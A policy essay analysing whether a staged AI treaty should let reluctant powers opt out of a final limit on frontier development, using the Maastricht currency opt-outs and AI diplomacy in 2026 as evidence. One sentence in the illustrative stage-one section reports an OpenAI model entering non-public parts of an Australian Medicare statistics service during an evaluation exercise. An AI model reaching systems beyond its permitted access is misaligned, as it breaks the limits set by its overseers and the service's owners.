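# Opt-outs from the final stage of an AI treaty: the Maastricht precedent and its effect on compliance

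## Staged agreements, opt-outs and the state of AI diplomacy

A staged agreement is a treaty whose obligations become more demanding in set steps. Governments tend to use one when they agree on a direction but not on how far to go. Suppose governments are negotiating a staged agreement on artificial intelligence, and a state with a leading AI industry is willing to report serious incidents involving its models and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but will not accept a limit on what its companies may develop. The other states must decide whether to admit it on those terms or only if it accepts every obligation.

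European governments faced a similar choice in 1991 and 1992. The Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, set out three stages leading to a single currency. Member states would free the movement of capital (which they had begun doing in 1990), then bring their economies and central banks into line, and finally fix their exchange rates permanently and hand monetary policy to a common central bank. Ten of the twelve members committed to all three stages. Britain and Denmark negotiated protocols that let them belong to the Union without joining the last stage. The euro was introduced in 1999 without them. Britain was still using the pound when it left the Union in 2020, and Denmark still uses the krone.

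Opinions on whether an AI treaty should offer the same kind of opt-out fall into roughly three groups. Some people think an opt-out brings in states that would otherwise stay out, so the other members at least get their incident reports and inspection records. Others think it weakens the commitment of the states that accepted everything, because they must watch a rival do what they have given up. A third group would let states differ in their timetables but not in the obligations they end up with. Maastricht's lessons may not carry over, since a currency is very different from a limit on AI. But it is a rare case in which a major power stayed inside a treaty while exempt from its central project, and there are now more than thirty years of evidence on how the member states behaved afterwards.

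### Opt-outs and the devices that resemble them

An opt-out is a negotiated right, written into a treaty, that exempts a party from one part of it. The other parties consent to the exemption by ratifying the same text. It has no expiry date, and the rest of the treaty still binds the state that holds it. In a staged agreement, states can therefore be full members, which accept every stage, opted-out parties, which accept every stage except the final one, or outsiders, which have not joined.

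Treaty lawyers have several other ways of loosening an obligation, and it is easy to run them together with opt-outs:

- A reservation is a statement that one state makes on its own, when it signs or ratifies, to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988 on the condition that no dispute involving it could go to the International Court of Justice without its specific consent.
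- A derogation is a temporary exemption that ends when the state meets stated conditions. Greece failed the economic tests for the euro in 1998, stayed outside under a derogation, and joined in 2001 once the other governments judged that it had passed. (Human rights lawyers use the same word for suspending a right in an emergency, which is a different thing.)
- A grace period ends on a date, whatever the state has or has not achieved by then. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed developing countries a ten-year delay in applying its controls.
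- Withdrawal ends membership altogether. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice.

A state that disliked an AI treaty's limit on development could not count on escaping it by reservation. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on making treaties, bars reservations that a treaty forbids or that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An exemption from the main limit in a treaty about limits looks clearly incompatible, and drafters could remove any doubt by banning reservations outright. The reluctant state would therefore need the other states to agree to its exemption, which gives them bargaining power and ensures that everyone knows about the exemption before committing.

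A state can join a treaty as a full member, receive any benefits of membership, and later withdraw, after which it owes neither restraint nor reports. A party that opts out never promises the restraint, but it must keep reporting.

The boundary between an opt-out and a derogation is less firm than their definitions suggest, because a derogation can last as long as an opt-out if the exempt state controls whether it meets the conditions.

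### A three-stage treaty for illustration

The treaty below is an illustration, much simpler than anything negotiators would sign. Fuller texts exist, including a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

In stage one, each party promptly tells the others about serious incidents involving its AI models, and the parties share methods and results from tests for dangerous capabilities. A report might describe an incident like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The parties would have to settle in stage one whether such an event should trigger a warning between governments.

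Stage two adds registration and inspection of large chip clusters. Each party declares every site with more than an agreed number of advanced AI chips, and inspectors visit to count the chips and see what they are being used for.

The third and final stage is a binding limit on frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. It could be a compute cap, a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. It could instead require a halt once models cross a capability threshold, such as the ability to do most AI research without human help.

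Inspection comes before the limit because a compute cap is hard to check without it. The computing power that goes into a training run is roughly

C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p is the number of arithmetic operations that one chip can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed which the developer achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, running at 40% of full speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If the cap stood at 10²⁶ operations, this cluster would reach it in about 29 days, and after 100 days it would have passed it more than threefold. An inspector who knows only the number of chips therefore knows how fast a developer could break the cap, but not whether it has done so. For that, inspectors also need records of what ran on the chips and for how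 long.

Inspectors can check a compute cap during a training run, but the cap becomes looser over time as developers learn to get more capable models from the same computing power. A capability threshold directly limits what people worry about, but it depends on tests good enough to detect the capability, and nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained. The choice between a cap and a threshold matters fairly little for opt-outs, because either would restrict what a country's leading companies may build, whereas the first two stages restrict only what they may keep from other governments.

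Under this treaty, inspectors from the full members would count an opted-out party's chips and read its logs while it trained models that the full members had agreed not to train. The full members would know much more about that party than about a state outside the treaty, but the treaty would give them no right to stop the training.

### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty limiting frontier AI exists, so negotiators can still choose whether to allow opt-outs from one. The diplomacy of 2026 shows which parts of such a treaty the main powers might accept.

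The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet with two results, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026): a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks concern only future superhuman systems. China announced the same two items in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S.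 agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), in nearly the same words apart from the name "super intelligence".

This is a small and loosely defined part of stage one. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it, what threshold an incident had to meet or what either government should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

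American officials have also said explicitly where they want the process to stop. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks on the incident channel, set out a more cooperative agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). But the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

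Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition". These quotes come from an aggregator, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), so the wording may not be exact. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

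Even a well-specified version of the military pledge would not belong to stage three, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, and a state could honour it fully while training models of any size. Neither result defines what counts as an incident. BigGo Finance quotes Trump on the day of the meeting as opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and saying he would not allow them. Three days earlier, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

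The reluctant state in the opening question is only partly hypothetical. The United States in late 2026 accepts some reporting and rejects a limit on development. Whether it would accept inspection is much less certain, since what Kratsios wrote could easily cover a foreign inspectorate. China's language is warmer. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi said in Washington that AI development should always remain under human control, but he was stating a principle, not offering to stop at any particular point. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry.

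Other states have organised without waiting for the two to agree. On July 16, 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it, and the founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States is not among them. China says the body's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, a much broader and softer aim than limiting development.

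A different group comes closer to asking for one. In September, just before the UN General Assembly, 21 countries including the Netherlands called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Neither the United States nor China took part, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

That absence is a difference from Maastricht, where two of the twelve states stayed out of the final stage but Germany, the largest economy, took part. If the United States and China both opted out of the final stage of an AI treaty, the full members would be states that do little of the AI development that stage is meant to limit.

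Some of the pressure for restraint has come from inside the industry. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's work, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that leaders of other companies also made commitments that month. The firms can withdraw these commitments, which bind no government. In his announcement, Amodei also worried that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. A full member of an AI treaty would have the same worry about a party that had opted out.

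## What Britain and Denmark negotiated at Maastricht and Edinburgh

Two protocols to the Maastricht Treaty, one for Britain and one for Denmark, set out what obligations a country outside the single currency would still have to the countries inside it, and which of their decisions it could still vote on. After Danish voters rejected the treaty, the heads of government added a decision for Denmark at Edinburgh in December 1992.

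### The three stages and the entry tests

A committee of central bank governors and outside experts, chaired from 1988 by Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, proposed the three-stage plan. Stage one, which freed capital movements, needed no new treaty and began on July 1, 1990. Central banks also began to consult each other more closely, according to the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Economic and Monetary Union (EMU)*.

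Stage two began on January 1, 1994. A new European Monetary Institute helped central banks coordinate and prepared for the single currency, but each country kept control of its own monetary policy. Central banks had to stop lending to governments. The treaty text (United Nations Treaty Series, 1993) also required governments to "endeavour to avoid" excessive deficits and, "as appropriate", to start making their central banks independent.

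Stage three, the single currency under the ECB, began on January 1, 1999. The duty to try to avoid excessive deficits became a duty to avoid them, and a government that persistently failed to do so could be fined.

France and Italy secured a starting date for stage three even though Germany did not want to be tied to a timetable, as Gerbet recounts in *The Intergovernmental Conference (IGC) on Economic and Monetary Union* (2003). Heads of government had until the end of 1996 to decide whether a majority of states was ready and to pick a date. If they had not set one by the end of 1997, stage three would start automatically in 1999 with whichever states qualified. The Bank of England's *The Maastricht agreement on economic and monetary union* (February 1992) pointed out that in theory two countries would be enough. All twelve states, including Britain and Denmark, also signed a protocol promising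 not to prevent the others from going ahead.

To enter stage three, a state had to pass these tests:

- Its inflation over the previous year could be at most 1.5 percentage points above that of, at most, the three member states with the most stable prices. If those three had inflation of 2%, the ceiling would be 3.5%.
- Its government deficit could be at most 3% of GDP, unless the deficit had fallen substantially and was close to 3%, or the excess was small, exceptional and temporary.
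- Its government debt could be at most 60% of GDP, unless the ratio was falling towards 60% at a satisfactory pace.
- Its currency had to have stayed within the normal margins of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which limited how far European currencies could move against each other, for at least two years without severe tensions. The government could not have devalued on its own initiative in that time.
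- Its long-term interest rates could be at most 2 percentage points above those of the same low-inflation countries.

The state's central bank law also had to be compatible with the treaty. The exceptions to the deficit and debt limits reflect an argument during the negotiations. Italy, with a deficit near 10% of GDP, thought that joining should be a political choice and not depend on economic criteria alone. Germany disagreed, and France proposed taking trends into account. The resulting numerical tests still left a good deal to the judgment of the heads of government, who would decide by a weighted majority vote.

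### Why the other states agreed

The treaty could not enter into force unless all twelve states ratified it, and the British prime minister, John Major, would not commit Britain to a single currency. He told Parliament in November 1991 that whether to join, not only when, would be a separate decision for government and Parliament, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the European Community* (1991). Four years later, he recalled telling the other leaders that without a provision for this there would be no treaty.

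This threat was weaker than it sounds. In the same speech to Parliament, Major conceded that Britain could block an amendment to the existing treaties but could not stop the other eleven from making a separate treaty. In *Mr Major's Comments on Maastricht* (1996), from the John Major Archive, he calls the veto "more theoretical than real". But a separate treaty would have forced the eleven to build a monetary union outside the treaties they already shared, and Britain would have lost its say over the terms of a currency that was going to affect its economy anyway. An exemption had fewer drawbacks for both sides.

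Some weeks before the summit, Major had agreed a general principle with Delors, the German chancellor Helmut Kohl and the Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers, who was to chair the meeting: "no lock-out, no vetoes". Britain would not stop the others, and they would not shut Britain out. Major says that he deliberately left the detail until last, because an early concession on the currency would have made it harder to ask for anything else. (This is his own account, and he had reasons to present the outcome as the product of skilful bargaining.)

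He had only modest influence over the rules for other states. In November he had wanted at least eight states to be ready before stage three could start, and he expected the heads of government to take that decision unanimously. The final treaty allowed a weighted majority to decide and, for a start in 1999, set no minimum number of states. He had also argued against fines in stage three, saying that markets would discipline governments better. The treaty included the fines but exempted Britain from them. The exemption probably made the stricter rules easier to agree, since Britain had little reason left to resist provisions that could not be used against it.

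Major would have preferred every state to have the same option, but the other governments did not want it. A general right to stay out would have let any of them reconsider in the late 1990s, which the fixed date was meant to prevent.

The leaders handled employment law differently at the same summit. Britain refused new Community powers in that field, so they dropped the chapter from the main treaty. The other eleven states made an agreement among themselves, and all twelve signed a protocol letting the eleven use the Community's institutions to carry it out. In practice this worked much like an opt-out, because Britain was not bound and did not vote. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise put the final stage in a side agreement among willing states and keep the main text free of exemptions.

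Denmark's constitution allowed a transfer of sovereignty only if five-sixths of the members of parliament approved it, or if a simple majority of parliament and a majority of voters in a referendum did. So the Danish government could not promise in 1991 that its voters would accept the single currency several years later, and its protocol gave this as the reason for special treatment.

Both exemptions had the same legal force as the treaty, as Major confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The other states could not withdraw them without amending the treaty, which would have required British and Danish consent.

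### The British protocol

The preamble to the eleven-paragraph *Protocol on certain provisions relating to the United Kingdom* (EUR-Lex, 1992) recognised that Britain had no obligation to enter stage three "without a separate decision to do so by its government and Parliament". Paragraph 1 required Britain to say whether it intended to join before ministers assessed which states qualified. If it said nothing, it had no obligation to join. Most of the remaining paragraphs would take effect once Britain gave notice that it was staying out.

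Under paragraph 3, Britain would not count towards the majority of states needed for an early start. Under paragraph 4, it kept its powers over monetary policy.

Paragraph 5 lists the treaty articles that would not apply to Britain. Most concern how the currency is run: the tasks of the ECB, its control over banknotes, its power to make regulations, and the conversion of national currencies at fixed rates. The list also includes the articles on central bank independence. Major told reporters on the night of the deal that the Bank of England would become independent if and when Britain entered stage three, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Press Conference in Maastricht* (1991).

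The rest of the list comes from the article on excessive deficits, and here the drafters cut an enforcement procedure in two. The full procedure ran as follows:

1. Each government reports its deficit and debt to the Commission, the Community's executive body.
2. If either figure fails its test, the Commission writes a report.
3. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, decides whether the deficit is excessive.
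4. If it is, the Council privately recommends that the government correct it within a set period.
5. If the government takes no effective action, the Council may publish its recommendations.
6. If the government still does not act, the Council may give it formal notice to take particular measures by a deadline.
7. If the government does not comply with the notice, the Council may impose sanctions. It can demand an interest-free deposit, impose a fine, require the government to publish extra information before it sells bonds, or ask the European Investment Bank to reconsider its lending to the country.

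Steps one to five applied to Britain, but steps six and seven and the binding duty to avoid excessive deficits did not. Other governments could examine Britain's budget, declare its deficit excessive and criticise it publicly, but they could not order Britain to change course or fine it.

Under paragraph 6, Britain kept some duties and benefits. It still had to endeavour to avoid excessive deficits and treat its exchange rate policy as a matter of common interest. A committee of officials would monitor its monetary and financial situation. In return, Britain remained eligible for help from the other states if it had a balance of payments crisis. The treaty's general provisions on economic surveillance also still applied, so Britain had to keep sending the Commission information about important economic measures.

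Paragraph 7 suspended Britain's vote on Council acts under the articles that did not apply to it, and excluded it from choosing the president and executive board of the ECB. The suspension did not cover the article on the entry tests, so Britain kept its vote on which other states were fit to join a currency it was staying out of. It could also vote on whether another member's deficit was excessive, but not on whether to fine that member.

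Paragraphs 8 and 9 deal with the ECB's statute. The Bank of England would contribute to the ECB's operating costs, as would the central banks of states with derogations. The Bank's governor would sit on the ECB's General Council, a secondary body for matters concerning all member states, including exchange rates between the new currency and the old ones.

Paragraph 10 let Britain change its mind at any time after stage three began, and gave it a right to join "provided only that it satisfies the necessary conditions". On paper, the members could not demand political concessions in return for entry. They kept some leverage, because the Council would judge whether Britain met the conditions, and every state already using the currency would have to agree to the rate for converting pounds to euros. The Bank of England would also have to pay its full share of the ECB's capital and transfer part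 of its foreign reserves. Major described the arrangement to reporters as a "two-way option". He had told Parliament three weeks earlier that it was really a right to opt in.

The last paragraph allowed the British government to keep its Ways and Means facility, in effect an overdraft at the Bank of England, for as long as Britain stayed out of stage three. The stage-two ban on central bank lending to governments would otherwise have ended the facility. The Bank of England thought Britain need not start making its central bank independent until it committed to stage three. The British government described itself as fully committed to stage two, but its exemption also covered these two parts of that stage.

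### How Denmark's exemption differed

The Danish protocol, in the version EUR-Lex publishes, has only five paragraphs because the drafters reused the rules for states with a derogation. Denmark would tell the Council whether it meant to take part in stage three. If it gave notice that it would not, all those rules would apply to it, and it would be treated legally much like a country that had failed the entry tests. Like Britain, it would not count towards the majority needed for an early start.

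The Commission and the ECB had to review states with ordinary derogations at least every two years, and the Council could end a derogation once the state passed the tests. Under paragraph 4, this process could begin for Denmark only if Denmark asked, so the country could pass every test indefinitely and still stay out.

Because Denmark's terms came from the general rules on derogations and Britain's from a purpose-built list, Denmark kept more obligations.

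| | Britain | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| If the government gave no notice | No obligation to join | No exemption, so the ordinary rules applied |
| Excessive deficits | Had to endeavour to avoid them | Had to avoid them |
| Formal notices and fines over deficits | Exempt | Exempt |
| Central bank independence | Not required | Required |
| Central bank lending to government | Could keep its existing overdraft | Banned |
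| Who could start the process of joining | Britain | Denmark |

Denmark made a stricter promise on deficits than Britain did, but faced no stronger penalty for breaking it. Neither country could be fined, and the treaty barred the Commission and other states from suing a government for breaching the duty to avoid excessive deficits. Central bank independence was a more substantial difference, because it required Denmark to have particular laws and the bar on lawsuits did not cover it.

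### The referendums and the Edinburgh decision

The Danish parliament approved the treaty in May 1992 by 125 votes to 25, according to EUR-Lex's *Denmark*. Avoiding a referendum required the votes of five-sixths of the parliament's 179 members, or 150, so the treaty went to a referendum. On June 2, 50.7% of voters rejected it.

The other eleven states could not go ahead without Denmark. According to Hansard's *Maastricht Treaty*, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament that summer that he could not imagine the treaty entering into force without Danish assent, and that the Danes had asked for time. Renegotiation was also unattractive, because any change to the text would have needed approval in every member state.

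On October 30, Denmark sent the other governments a document called "Denmark in Europe", which listed its concerns, including defence, citizenship of the Union, justice and home affairs, and the third stage of monetary union. The heads of government replied on December 12 in Edinburgh with a decision that did not change the treaty text. The decision's full text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Decision of the Heads of State and Government* (1994).

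On the currency, the decision recorded Denmark's notice that it would not take part in stage three. Denmark would keep its existing powers over monetary policy and would not be bound by economic rules that applied only to participants. It would take part fully in stage two and continue to cooperate on exchange rates. Most of this followed from the protocol that Denmark already had, but the government had now claimed an exemption that the protocol had left as an option, and voters would know this before they voted again.

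The decision also stated that citizenship of the Union did not replace national citizenship, and that Denmark would not take part in Union decisions with defence implications. Denmark did not intend to use these provisions to stop other members from cooperating more closely. The heads of government specified that the arrangements applied to Denmark and to no other existing or future member. Denmark could give up all or part of them at any time, but it would then have to apply in full the measures the Union had adopted by then.

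In a second referendum on May 18, 1993, 56.8% voted in favour, up 7.5 percentage points in less than a year. It is hard to know how much the currency exemption contributed to the increase, since the Edinburgh decision also dealt with several other concerns and voters may also have worried about what a second rejection would mean for Denmark. But Danes had rejected the treaty in the first referendum even though its protocol already gave their government the right, but not the obligation, to stay out of the currency.

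The treaty entered into force on November 1, 1993. Two days later, Denmark notified the Council that it would stay out of stage three. The current *Protocol (No 16) on certain provisions relating to Denmark* (2020) cites that notice as the basis of Denmark's exemption.

### Design features that an AI treaty could copy

- Named states only. The exemptions belonged to Britain and Denmark, and no other government could claim one by pointing to theirs. An AI treaty could likewise name the exempt parties, so that a state joining later could not claim the same terms.
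- Retained duties. Both countries still had to supply economic data, submit to reviews and accept public criticism, and they contributed to some shared costs. In an AI treaty these would be the duties of the first two stages.
- Lost votes. Neither country could vote on the running of the currency, and both had promised not to block it. An opted-out party to an AI treaty would have no vote on where to set a compute cap. Drafters would have to decide separately whether it could vote on another party's compliance, as Britain could at the earlier steps of the deficit procedure.
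- An open door. Either country could ask to join later if it passed the same kind of tests as everyone else. For a compute cap, the test might be that inspectors had accounted for all the state's large chip clusters and found no training run above the limit.
- No time limit. Neither protocol had an expiry date or obliged its holder to reconsider, and the other states could not end an exemption because the country had become ready to join.

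## The case that opt-outs bring reluctant states into the agreement

Supporters of opt-outs usually begin by arguing that an exemption should be compared only with outcomes that are still possible. A treaty binding every state to every stage would be better than one with an exemption, but it is not available if a leading AI power has refused the final stage. The other states can then go ahead without that power, weaken the final stage until it agrees, or exempt it. If they will not go ahead without it and it rejects even a weak limit, the only alternative to an exemption is no treaty. Supporters think an exemption is better than any of these alternatives.

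Several European governments reasoned similarly when they negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI. Germany, France, Spain and others thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text that few countries would join, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). They could accept a less ambitious text because the EU's AI Act would bind them to more detailed rules regardless.

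### Four arguments applied to the illustrative treaty

One argument is that an opt-out removes a veto. *The Choice for Differentiated Europe* (Winzen and Schimmelfennig, 2015) notes that when one EU member blocks a treaty change, the others can exempt that member, as they did at Maastricht, or make a separate treaty, as the founders of the Schengen free-travel area did in 1985. The paper also analyses EU treaties from 1993 to 2013 and finds that, when members revised the main treaties, exemptions were more likely for countries with strong national identities and for policies close to the core of state power, such as the currency, the army and the police. Washington and Beijing would probably see a limit on frontier AI as close to that core too.

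An AI treaty would not amend an existing one, so no state could legally veto it unless the talks took place in a body that works by consensus. A leading power could still block it in practice if other governments refused to restrain their companies while that power remained wholly outside. Under the illustrative treaty, the leading power would join the first two stages, and the other states would settle the final stage among themselves. It is less clear whether they would then go ahead. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig point out in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union* that disagreement among states could just as plausibly end in stagnation as in exemptions and progress.

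Willing states can also set a more demanding final stage if the reluctant one is exempt from it. Suppose they want a compute cap of 10²⁶ operations and the reluctant state will accept nothing below 10²⁸. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach the lower cap in about 29 days and the higher one in almost eight years. A treaty with the higher cap might therefore attract every state but restrain almost nobody. The gain from the stricter cap is much smaller, though, if the exempt state does most of the world's frontier development.

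The argument from information is probably the best of the four for AI. A state that keeps building the largest models will tend to meet new dangers first, so its incident reports would be more useful to other governments than reports from states that had stopped at the cap. Without those reports and the inspections, they would depend on intelligence agencies, company announcements and leaks. But this benefit requires the exempt state to admit foreign inspectors to a programme it considers too important to limit. If the United States, which has so far agreed only to a channel for incidents, wanted an exemption from stage two as well, most of the benefit would disappear.

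Membership might also change what the exempt state wants. Officials who host inspectors for several years may find them less intrusive than they feared, and if the final stage goes well for the full members, joining it will look less risky. This is the most speculative argument. Neither Britain nor Denmark ever adopted the euro, and the political scientist Alkuin Kölliker argued that reluctant states join mainly when the others can exclude them from the benefits.

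### Whether more members means weaker obligations

Scholars of international cooperation have long worried that a treaty with more members has to be less demanding. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, suggested that founders could reduce this trade-off by admitting members in sequence, starting with the states that want the most cooperation. They assume that states differ in how much cooperation they want and that members share a common policy.

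An invented example shows why the order in which states join can matter. Suppose seven states want restraint levels of 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all seven found the treaty together and choose a common level by majority vote, they will settle on 5, the preference of the state in the middle. If the top three start alone, they will choose 9. Suppose also that lowering the level takes a two-thirds majority, and that another state will join if 9 is closer to what it wants than 0, which is what it gets by staying out. The state that wants 5 will join, and the other three will stay out. The new member and the state that wants 8 would both prefer a lower level, but they are only two of four members and cannot change it. The treaty then has four members at level 9 instead of seven at level 5.

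Taken literally, this is advice to keep reluctant states out until they are ready. An opt-out applies the sequence only to the final stage. The committed states write that stage's rules, while the others take part in the first two stages. For this arrangement to work, opted-out parties must have no vote on the final stage, much as at Maastricht. The example also assumes that a state that stays out does not benefit from others' restraint. If it did, the state that wants 5 would have no reason to accept 9.

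In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) modelled bargaining among self-interested states and found that, for a broad class of problems, admitting more members does not make an agreement shallower. The supposed trade-off comes from assuming that all members must set their policies at an identical level. If they can set different levels, a reluctant state can join with a weak commitment and leave the others' commitments unchanged.

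Gilligan also doubted that successful organisations had been as selective as the sequential account implies. The members of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, admitted some of the world's most protectionist states, including India in 1948. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and its founders do not seem to have limited membership to states that supported fixed exchange rates.

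A much cruder model than Gilligan's shows how this applies to an opt-out. Let each full member i restrain its AI industry by an amount rᵢ. It gains bᵢ from every unit of restraint by any full member, and its own restraint costs it cᵢrᵢ²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. If the full members choose the levels that maximise their combined gain, each one sets

rᵢ = B / cᵢ

where B is the sum of all their b's. The opted-out party does not appear in the formula, so admitting it to the first two stages does not make the final stage any shallower.

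AI may not fit this formula, because restraint costs more when a rival carries on. If each unit of restraint also costs a member d in lost ground to the rival, the formula becomes

rᵢ = (B − d) / cᵢ

With B = 10, c = 1 and d = 4, restraint falls from 10 to 6, but the full members face this loss whether the rival has an opt-out or never joined. Supporters of opt-outs can therefore accept that rivalry weakens the final stage and still deny that the exemption causes this. They would be wrong if refusing the exemption would have made the rival a full member, or if membership helped the rival move faster, for example by giving it the others' test results.

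Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful, since compliance burdens some states more than others, but that negotiating many separate, tailored agreements takes a lot of work. A single treaty that exempts one or two named states gets some of the benefit of tailoring without much of that work.

Research on actual agreements does not settle how common the trade-off is. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, cites evidence that agreements with deeper commitments on paper started with more members, but argues that a trade-off could develop later, as more states join. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, by contrast, expect a trade-off in initial agreements among groups of states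 but none in the follow-up agreements.

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) argues that the usual framing of this dilemma is too simple because depth has several dimensions. This seems right for the illustrative treaty, whose second stage requires extensive monitoring but little restraint. A state might accept monitoring much more readily than restraint, or the reverse.

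### Flexibility as insurance

Other scholars treat flexible terms as a kind of insurance. A government may promise more if it can limit its losses when a treaty proves more burdensome than expected. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer analyses withdrawal clauses in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) and reservations in *Not Fully Committed?* (2006) along these lines, assuming that governments weigh a treaty's benefits against risks they cannot yet measure. An easier way out should attract more ratifications, but it also gives governments less reason to invest in compliance, so drafters have to avoid making it too easy.

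The political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled a related problem in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). She assumes that states expect to gain from an agreement but are unsure how the gains will be divided until they learn from experience, and that renegotiation is burdensome. If the uncertainty is large compared with that burden, states do better to agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. One of her cases is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

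This reasoning applies to AI because nobody can say today how much a compute cap would harm a particular country in 2030. But it supports flexibility for governments that are unsure, and the American government in late 2026 does not appear to be one of them. Its officials object to global governance of AI as such, so an easier withdrawal clause would probably not change their minds. A government that is only hesitant might join if the treaty had an expiry date or a right to withdraw, in which case negotiators who offered it an opt-out would concede more than they needed to.

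### What happened when AI-related agreements offered a choice

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. When it negotiated its AI convention, one of the main disputes was whether to cover private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work that companies do for public bodies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed this position. EU officials wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments exempt them.

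Hoxtell calls the American proposal the opt-in model and the European one the opt-out model. The American model prevailed, so each party may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to companies, but the European Commission secured a requirement that parties declare their choice when they ratify. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always held that a binding treaty should cover private actors.

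When it proposed ratification, the European Commission (2025) explained that a party that does not apply the convention's obligations to companies must still address the risks those companies create through other appropriate measures. The choice is therefore narrower than the label "opt-in" suggests, but it still leaves a lot of discretion. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thought the opt-in meant the treaty was not especially binding, according to GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*.

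The convention opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratifications for most of November. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

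American negotiators insisted that the United States could not sign on any other terms, so the choice probably did bring it in, and perhaps some of the countries that backed it. But so far they have only signed, and a signature does not bind them to carry out the convention. None of the four governments that asked for the choice has ratified, while the EU, which argued against it, has. Two years is not very long for ratification, so the four could still ratify.

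The same negotiations also diluted the convention. American officials wanted it to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits there. The EU and other states would not agree, and the final text excludes national security for everyone. An exemption for particular governments would have kept the others bound by limits in that area.

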